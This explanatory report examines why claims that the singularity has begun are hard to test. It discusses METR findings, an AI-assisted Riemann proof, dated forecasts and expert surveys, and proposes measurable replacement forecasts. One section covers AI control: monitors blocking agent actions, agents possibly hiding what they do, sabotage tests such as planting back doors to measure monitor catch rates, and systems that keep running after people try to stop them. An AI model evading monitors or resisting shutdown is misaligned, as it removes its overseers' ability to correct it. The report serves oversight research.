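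Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI has to do more research work, that work has to increase total research effort despite limited computing power, and that effort has to produce better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in the work they did. The second link also looks stronger, because progress doubled without computing power holding it back. This rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour would achieve little without extra chips, but a chip shortage could still slow progress later. He revised his view of the third link only slightly.

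Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He also thinks an explosion afterwards is more likely than he had thought, but far from inevitable. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts people could cope with that pace.

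## Why is the singularity so hard to forecast or refute?

Nobody could run a study to find out whether the singularity has begun, because people don't agree on what would count as evidence. METR knew what to measure when it estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and it still needed eleven weeks and a lot of private data.

### One proof, four verdicts

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis than Riemann's own. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five days later, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics had verified the proof.

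Commentators drew at least four conclusions from the same proof:

- Musk said it showed that superintelligence already exists.
- VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that this was "not yet" a post-human singularity, because people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed".
- Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that even AGI had arrived, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the AI for months.
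- Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took it as a warning. He compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the production line could get there.

Yudkowsky added that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other problem, as the one whose solution would signal dangerously advanced AI. People had chosen this test in advance, and nobody could fudge the result, but it still settled nothing because they had never agreed on what passing would prove.

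Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the method will work elsewhere. Marcus compares the proof to the chess program Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on brute force and led to little outside chess. He points out that the AI relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing similar. Yudkowsky expects the method to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Future results could show which of them is right, even if people still disagree about what "singularity" means.

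### Marcus goes through the definitions

In the summer, after Altman said that the singularity had arrived, Marcus checked the claim against several definitions. If the singularity means technology beyond human control, he said, it hasn't arrived, because people can still switch AI off. If it means people merging with AI through brain implants and becoming much smarter, as Kurzweil had told *Time*, he said that clearly hasn't happened. He also didn't think people had reached a point where they can no longer see into the future. He found "laughable" the idea that a machine far beyond any human, as in Good's paper, already exists. He also noted that the promised age of abundance hadn't come, and that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again.

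This is a good way to answer a vague claim, and it works well against Musk, who says superintelligence is already here. It works less well against Altman and Hassabis, who mostly claimed that AI had begun to speed up research. Marcus didn't test that definition, which is the easiest to satisfy, but he conceded that Hassabis's "foothills" phrase was "safer".

His answer about foresight also looks weaker now. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a Riemann proof in 2035 a week before one appeared. This shows that people can be wrong by nine years about something that is about to happen, though one miss in mathematics doesn't make the whole future unpredictable.

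### The ten tasks

Marcus proposed testing Good's definition by counting how many of ten tasks AI can do. He had drawn up the tasks for a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

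An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks: following a new film, following a new novel, writing an accurate obituary, and learning a new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four would stretch the best people alive. Three must be done with little or no human help: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The fourth is translating arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check.

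In the summer, Marcus put AI's score at "no more than two". By 2 September, he put it at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). The two counts are compatible, but readers can't check them because he didn't give task-by-task results for either.

Zero is hard to defend after November. The bet's suggested test for translating proofs requires AI to succeed with 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that test, because the AI was helping to create a new proof, not translating somebody else's. But a system that can write 17.4 million lines of checked mathematics could probably translate most ordinary papers. Those lines are also relevant to the coding task, since Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, although few customers want a program of that kind.

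The Nobel-calibre discovery is more debatable. The Riemann hypothesis is important enough, if the judges count mathematics as science, but Alpöge gave more guidance than "little or no human involvement" allows. OpenAI's 372 results in October took about three hours of computing each, which suggests much less guidance, but it is less clear that any of them shifted a paradigm.

Marcus wrote about the Riemann proof two days after it appeared and did not revise his count. A fair score in December might be one or two, and judging most of the other tasks depends on taste. Two judges could read the same novel and disagree about whether it was of Pulitzer calibre. The bet gives a panel of judges broad discretion to settle such disagreements, so it will at least produce an answer, but no one has appointed a similar panel for the singularity.

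### No deadline and no threshold

When Musk wrote in January that "we have entered the Singularity", he set no date by which anything further had to happen. If AI progress stopped in 2028, someone who had said that the singularity was in its "very early stages" could answer that it had merely paused. Vinge thought that a soft takeoff might last more than a century, so a claim like this could remain unrefuted throughout the lifetimes of everyone who made it.

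Predictions of the end of the world used to be easier to refute because they more often came with dates. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, collected about 280 dated doomsday predictions, starting with one by a Jewish sect in the years 66 to 70. Shendruk observes that the most prominent warnings today rarely have dates and are usually stated as risks or probabilities. A probability can still be useful if it comes with a defined event and a deadline, both of which the claim "It has begun" lacks.

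A gradual change also has no natural threshold. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in 2026, by the company's own measure. If that share rose steadily to 100% over the next three years, someone who thought the singularity began at 50% would date it about a year from now, while someone who chose 95% would date it almost two years later. Both would be using the same data, and neither would be mistaken. VentureBeat's announcement that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" has this problem, since any long change passes dozens of possible thresholds. Marcus doubts that there will ever be "a single magic moment", because intelligence has many dimensions and AI advances along them at different speeds.

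### Curves that start alike

Even with an agreed measure, early data can't show where a trend is going. An exponential and a hyperbola both rise without limit, but many real trends follow an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens.

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) explains how an S-curve arises in a population of animals. While there is plenty of food and space, each animal adds about the same number of offspring, and the population grows roughly exponentially. As the animals multiply, they compete with each other, and growth per animal falls until the population settles at a fixed level. Biologists have fitted S-curves to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

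Suppose three technologies start at level 1 and grow at the same rate at first. One follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, another doubles every year, and the third grows hyperbolically, with mild feedback (r = 1.1 in the growth equation kAʳ).

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
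| 4 | 14 | 16 | 26 |
| 6 | 40 | 64 | 216 |
| 8 | 73 | 256 | about 3,250 |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 | about 135,000 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 32,768 | no value |

After two years, the highest curve is only 13% above the lowest. Real measurements of AI are much less precise than that. For example, METR's estimate of one model's time horizon in early 2026 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The curves are easy to tell apart by year 8, but that is too late for a forecast to be useful.

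The S-curve is especially misleading because its yearly gains keep growing until it is halfway to its ceiling, about six and a half years in. The only early clue is that its percentage growth falls, from 99% in the first year to 94% in the third. So larger gains every year don't show whether progress is about to flatten.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

In the best-documented forecast of a date for a singularity, the human population becomes infinite in November 2026. Von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published the forecast in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

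They suggested that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. Flies in a bottle only compete, but people can also cooperate, so a larger population might improve its living conditions and grow faster per head. The three researchers turned this idea into an equation and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The population N in year t came out as:

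N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is a hyperbola, with r of about 2 in the growth equation kAʳ. It fit the 24 estimates well, with a typical error of about 7%.

For the start of 1960, the calculation runs:

1. There are 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years left.
2. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1.
3. Dividing 1.79 × 10¹¹ by 64.1 gives about 2.8 billion people.

The real figure was roughly 3 billion. For the start of 2025, 1.87 years are left, and the same steps give about 96 billion people. The real figure was about 8.2 billion, so the formula's estimate was almost twelve times too high.

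In 1960 there were good reasons to take the curve seriously. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it, with the population figures of his own time, to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Their own extrapolation went only 4% beyond the period covered by their data, but on a hyperbola nearly all the growth happens in the last 4% of the time.

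The formula also did well after publication. The historian Alan MacEachern says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was slightly ahead of the formula. A forecaster in the early 1990s could have cited two thousand years of history and thirty years of successful prediction, and still been wrong about the next thirty years.

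Under the formula, each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. Shendruk calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Instead, the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the birth rate has roughly halved since. Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

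That choice broke the feedback loop. More people could still produce more inventions and better living conditions, but better conditions no longer led to faster population growth. Slate Star Codex suggests that AI could restore the loop by letting money buy more researchers, without anyone having more children. If so, hyperbolic growth could return in a different quantity, although AI research has limits of its own.

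It is less clear whether the forecast was meant seriously. According to the title page, the population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years. It didn't, so strictly speaking the forecast wasn't refuted. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected something to limit the population. The paper does discuss a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to hold its numbers steady, which would have required cutting the birth rate by about half. But von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

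Cohen says that von Foerster and his co-authors picked 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the forecast allowed for a doomsday as late as May 2032. But the formula also gives a population for every year. If doomsday moves to 2032 and the other numbers stay the same, it still gives about 25 billion people for the start of 2025, three times the actual number. People could therefore see the forecast going wrong decades before it was due. A singularity forecast can be checked this way only if the forecaster also says what should happen in the years before it.

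### If nobody can know what comes next

Vinge held that what follows the singularity is unknowable. If we take him literally, nothing that happened afterwards could count against this claim, whether the economy grew tenfold, collapsed or stayed as it was.

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version of this view with Deep Blue, whose moves only a player of its strength could predict. But a spectator who can't predict its moves can still safely predict that it will beat the local chess club's champion, and a match would test that prediction.

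The spectator does need to know that the program is trying to win. People may not know what a superintelligence is trying to do, and that matters more than whether they can follow its reasoning. If they ask it to prove a theorem and it is trying to help, they can predict that it will find a proof if one exists, and then check whether they were right. If they don't know its aims, they can predict little about their own lives from its skill at achieving them.

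The claim that the future is "absolutely unpredictable" is too strong, and it is easier to refute than it looks. A single detailed forecast written before the singularity that came true after it would be enough, as long as everyone agreed on when the singularity had started.

### The forecasts that had dates

Some forecasters did commit themselves to dates:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
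|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion in 1978 (a guess) | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Musk | 2017 | AI better than people at everything, around 2030 to 2040 | Open |
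| Musk | Before April 2024 | Full AGI in 2029 | Open |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | The same, possibly by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027 | First date due on 31 December |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Open |
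| Musk | September 2026 | AI beats "all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

Good's misses are weaker evidence about his judgement than they seem. He called the 1978 date a guess, and a forecast of "more probable than not" should sometimes fail. If a forecaster gives twenty events a 60% chance each, we should expect about eight of them not to happen. Judging a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts with probabilities, and most of the people in the table supplied only one or two, without probabilities.

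Musk's predicted date for AI that outdoes people has moved both earlier and later. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) describes his timeline as shrinking, while Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) describes him as pushing the date back. Each is right about a different period. Until 2024 he moved the date earlier, from the 2030s to 2029 and then to 2025, as *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) noted. Since then he has moved it later, from 2025 to 2026 or 2027 and then to 2027 or 2028, so for more than two years he has predicted that such AI is about one or two years away.

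Electrek, a harsh critic of Musk, points out that every year from 2019 to 2025 he said Tesla would deliver full self-driving by the end of the year, and it didn't. These missed deadlines are a reason to discount his dates, but they don't show whether AI in general is advancing quickly.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 as missed. Marcus had offered to bet $1 million against it, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million (Marcus, 2024, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk didn't respond and, according to Marcus, also ignored an offer to bet $1 million on his newer forecast for the end of 2027.

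Musk's forecast for the end of 2026 shows why a date alone doesn't make a forecast testable. At Davos in January, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said AI might be "smarter than any human" before 2026 was over. On 22 November he announced that superintelligence had arrived. By his own account, the forecast came true more than five weeks early. Marcus, who doesn't think AGI exists yet, would presumably call it wrong. Musk never said what AI had to be smarter at, so reaching the end of the year won't settle whether he was right.

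Musk's wording makes his other forecasts just as ambiguous. In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported a forecast for 2031. Musk had moved his date back by at least four years since January if he meant the intelligence of any one person, but had hardly moved it if he meant the intelligence of everyone combined.

Vinge's forecast has the same weakness, even though its limits are exact. If Musk is right about superintelligence, Vinge's forecast was also right, with four years left before its later limit. Marcus doesn't expect superintelligence this decade, and if he is right, the forecast is still open but will probably fail.

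Precise forecasts are easier to test. By 15 August, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the twelve predictions on its list. The only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 that year, which clearly met the standard. The list is short and deliberately limited to high-profile predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

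Sceptics can also lose bets on specific claims. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not be able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He could concede because the bet was about a particular kind of paper, and mathematicians know what their best journals accept.

### Is vagueness a fair complaint?

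One could defend the singularity by pointing out that "Industrial Revolution" is also vague, yet few people conclude that the revolution didn't happen or that the term is useless.

But historians don't use "Industrial Revolution" to make predictions. When they disagree about it, they can look at narrower questions, such as how much cotton British mills spun in 1800 or how much their workers earned. "Singularity" would be just as harmless if people used it only as a heading for claims they could check one by one.

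Vinge came closer to making a testable forecast than most people who use the term "singularity" today. Besides listing symptoms, he said that a levelling-off in computer hardware in the early 2000s would count against his prediction. Computers kept getting faster, but this falls far short of proving him right, because they could have done so without ever becoming intelligent.

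## What testable claims can replace it, and what do forecasters expect?

Turning "We are in the singularity" into a forecast requires a quantity to measure, a threshold, a date, and a source that will settle the answer. The source is easy to forget. After Altman announced the singularity last summer, two South African experts agreed on how to test his claim but disagreed about the result (van Rooyen, 2026, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*).

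Musk's sentence makes several claims at once, so it takes several forecasts to replace it. These four would do, and other thresholds would work as well if people fixed them in advance:

1. By the end of 2027, METR will report that AI time horizons are doubling in less than two months.
2. By the end of 2028, AI will do at least half of the research and development at a leading AI company with no human involvement, according to an outside evaluator with access to the company's records.
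3. In some year up to 2035, the world economy will be at least 10% larger than in any earlier year, after inflation, according to the International Monetary Fund.
4. By the end of 2028, an AI developer or a government will report that an AI system kept running for at least 24 hours after everyone responsible for it had tried to stop it.

### The pace of AI abilities

The forecast about time horizons requires accelerating change in the strict sense that doubling times must shrink. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the forecast would be false if growth merely continued at that rate. A strong feedback loop, in which each doubling of research effort made AI software four times as efficient, would bring the doubling time below two months by about June 2027. A weak loop might not do so until the spring of 2028, so the forecast could fail even if a slow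 acceleration had begun.

It may also become impossible to settle. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of the best models will grow from 27 hours to about 350 by the end of 2027, or nearly nine working weeks. To measure that, METR would have to find tasks that take skilled people two months and pay people to do them. A careful forecaster would say beforehand what happens if METR stops publishing a doubling time, for example that the forecast is void.

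Pretraining loss measures how well a language model can compress text after the first stage of its training, and it doesn't depend on human timings. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

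Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve in reply on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. A forecast based on loss would therefore miss much of the progress that prompted Musk's posts.

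Neither measure shows why progress is speeding up, or whether anyone can control the result. Time horizons are also weak evidence about work that nobody knows how to score.

### Research without people

The forecast about research covers recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has published figures close to those needed to test it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI does most of the work from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

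None of Anthropic's work had reached level 5 by August. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. That rise is very fast, but it can't continue at the same rate because a share can't exceed 100%. The share is a better measure of how close a company is to full automation than of whether progress is accelerating.

To calculate the figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. Because Anthropic makes Claude, a forecast with money or reputations at stake needs a more independent judge.

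The forecast also has to specify whether the list of tasks stays fixed or is updated. If Anthropic kept its July 2026 list for years, AI might eventually do everything on it while people had moved on to work that the list didn't include. If Anthropic drew up a new list every year, AI's share could stay level even as it took over one task after another. The updated list is closer to what people mean by research without humans.

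Measuring automation by the share of tasks AI does also treats all tasks as equally important. AI could do 95% of the tasks at a company where people still made every major decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and warns that none tracks automation perfectly. They include the number of researchers at a company, how those researchers spend their time, and their survey answers about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as which models to train and release.

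Outsiders can settle such a forecast only if companies give them access. This autumn, Anthropic required redactions but let METR publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. A forecast that relies on the evaluator's conclusion can therefore be settled without revealing trade secrets, although the public has to trust the evaluator. Anthropic has promised access to independent evaluators, who it says will monitor measures like these.

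Other companies may not follow, and any company could stop publishing just as its figures became important. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

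### Economic growth

The economic forecast measures accelerating change as most people would experience it. The world economy now grows by a little under 3% a year. At 10% a year, it would double in just over seven years instead of about 25. The forecast compares each year with the best earlier year because an economy that shrank by 10% and then recovered would grow by 11% just by returning to its earlier size.

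In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how an approaching singularity should show up in economic statistics. He defined the singularity as a boundary after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily businesses can replace other inputs, such as labour, with computers.

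Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation. The number of workers stays constant, and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. This means that if labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computers, businesses use 1.25% more computers per worker. Growth then accelerates in three steps:

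1. Computing gets cheaper relative to labour. Because the elasticity is above 1, businesses increase their use of computers by more than the price falls, so computers take a growing share of income.
2. Eventually computers produce nearly everything, and output depends on how many there are and how productive each one is.
3. Businesses reinvest part of the output in more computers. Each computer produces more than it did a year earlier, so the stock of computers grows at a rate that itself rises by about a tenth every year. Growth of 5% becomes growth of 10% in about seven years.

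In this model, economic growth keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation is constant. The economy would eventually grow faster than any exponential, but it would remain finite at every date.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model, including whether productivity growth is accelerating and whether capital's share of income is rising towards 100%. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100. Overcoming Bias reports that four of the six tests failed because the economy was moving in the opposite direction from the model's predictions.

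This was good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s, but some of the tests can't give much warning. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share would rise from 40% to 80% only after the effective amount of capital per worker grew nearly 7,800-fold. Technology improving by 10% a year would take about 94 years to produce that growth on its own, although investment would shorten that time. An intelligence explosion that began inside an AI company next year could be over before the national accounts showed anything unusual.

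The evidence hasn't changed much since Nordhaus wrote. The Financial Times's Alphaville observed in August that AI's economy-wide effects on productivity were still barely visible, and world economic growth is far below 10% a year. If Musk meant that economic growth had already taken off, his claim is wrong.

One of Nordhaus's tests might work better on individual AI companies than on the whole economy. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a company's research budget goes to computing. If AI replaced the researchers, that share should approach 100%, as capital's share of income does in Nordhaus's model. The share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it makes sense to track the number of researchers too.

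The economic forecast leaves out anything that doesn't pass through a market. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to economic output. People could also lose control of AI without any economic growth.

### Stopping and correcting AI

The forecast about a system that nobody can stop covers loss of control, the meaning of "singularity" that frightens people most. The Hugging Face breach wouldn't have counted, because OpenAI could shut its agents down once staff decided to. Criminals using a stolen model wouldn't count either, because they would be responsible for the model and wouldn't be trying to stop it.

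A forecast like this is easier to confirm than to refute. If nobody reports such an incident by the end of 2028, people may have kept control, or a company may have failed to notice an agent running on somebody else's computers. A sufficiently bad loss of control might also leave nobody able to report it.

Regular measurements would help. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system checks actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers.

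These numbers show that Anthropic can block many actions, but they don't include dangerous actions it missed. If fewer actions were blocked next year, the agents might be behaving better, or they might be getting better at hiding what they do.

Chan and colleagues suggest a test that could help separate the two. A company would tell an AI system to sabotage the company's research in a closed environment, for example by planting a back door in its code, and count how often its monitoring caught the attempts. If monitoring still caught 95% of attempts while the number of blocked actions fell, better behaviour would be the likelier explanation. The test wouldn't measure how often AI systems would attempt sabotage without instructions, and they might behave differently in a real workplace.

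None of this covers the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues described, in which people can still switch off every AI system but don't dare to. One useful sign would be what companies allow their agents to do. Chan and colleagues propose that each company keep a list of the actions AI may take without human approval. If the lists grew every year and companies never removed anything, people would be giving up control even if no agent had ever disobeyed.

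### What researchers and forecasters have been asked

Surveys have mostly asked AI researchers about the intelligence explosion, not the singularity. In a survey from 2016–17, people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 considered an argument that resembled Good's. It said that once AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The survey asked how likely this was to be "broadly correct":

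| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents doubted the argument, and 29% thought it was probably right. Unlike most announcements of the singularity, the question included a quantity, a threshold and a time limit. But respondents were judging whether an argument was sound, so their answers can't be checked until AI is doing nearly all research.

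*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that researchers in a larger survey in autumn 2023 gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once AI could do every task. The questions differed from those behind the earlier, lower-sounding answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers, partly because people who are good at building AI can be bad at forecasting it.

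Forecasting websites write stricter rules. Metaculus, where people compete to predict events, has asked when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, assemble a model Ferrari, and reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't assemble the car would not qualify. People with opposite views of AI could watch the attempt and agree on whether it succeeded, even though the requirements seem arbitrary.

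The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and successful forecasters, defined AGI by job performance in its spring survey. A system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

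The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Although the question defines AGI precisely, it is resolved by a vote, when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists.

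The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humans, so level 10 is the closest the panel came to forecasting his version of it. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

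The panel was too cautious on a shorter-term question. In April the best AI model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. This implies a doubling about every seven months, which had been METR's estimate a year earlier. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

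### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

Early this year, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this is plausible as early as next year.

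He changed his mind mainly because AI progressed so quickly in mathematics. He agrees with Toby Ord that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know what makes a model better and don't need an elegant theory of why. For them, trying thousands of ideas and keeping the ones that work would be enormously valuable.

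This is a good reason to expect AI to become very useful in AI research. It is weaker evidence for Patel's dates, because tests of new training methods are slow and expensive. Patel also cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of internal coding agents rose over the summer from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. The increase shows strong demand for AI's help but doesn't measure how much more the researchers discover with it.

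Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI's development. They disagreed mainly about what Erdil called the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips until it makes something like ten years of progress in six months.

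Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises the question as whether an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That deadline is nearly a year earlier than Erdil's, which could matter a lot if progress is as fast as Kokotajlo expects.

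### Different milestones or different expectations?

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
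| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An explosion produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Wording can shift the same people's forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be much closer. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

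The panel's date of 2050 also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we include it, AGI is as likely as not to arrive by around 2057.

Most of the gap between the panel and Patel, however, must come from different expectations rather than different milestones. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field about twenty years before the panel expects it to outperform 90th-percentile professionals, even though Patel's milestone is harder. The panel's limit on cost could account for a few of those years.

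Some of that difference may be due to timing. The panel answered in April and May, and Patel changed his mind over the following months, when AI solved famous mathematical problems and METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The average rating of AI's impact on Silver's scale among the panel's superforecasters had already risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. Nobody can tell how much of the gap will remain until the panel answers the same question again.

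Even Erdil, the more cautious guest on Patel's podcast, expects faster progress than the panel did. The panel's median figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Erdil sees up to about a 20% chance of something more powerful than AGI within three years.

His date of 2040 for full automation is harder to compare with Patel's 2030, because AI could match every expert years before businesses had automated all work, especially if that includes physical work. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Patel has long argued that models lack a basic ability to learn on the job.

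Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about the same milestone, because they judge the strength of the feedback loop differently. The outcome will only partly settle who judged it better. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, an explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's estimate by 2.5 to 1, while the absence of one would favour Erdil's by only 1.6 to 1.

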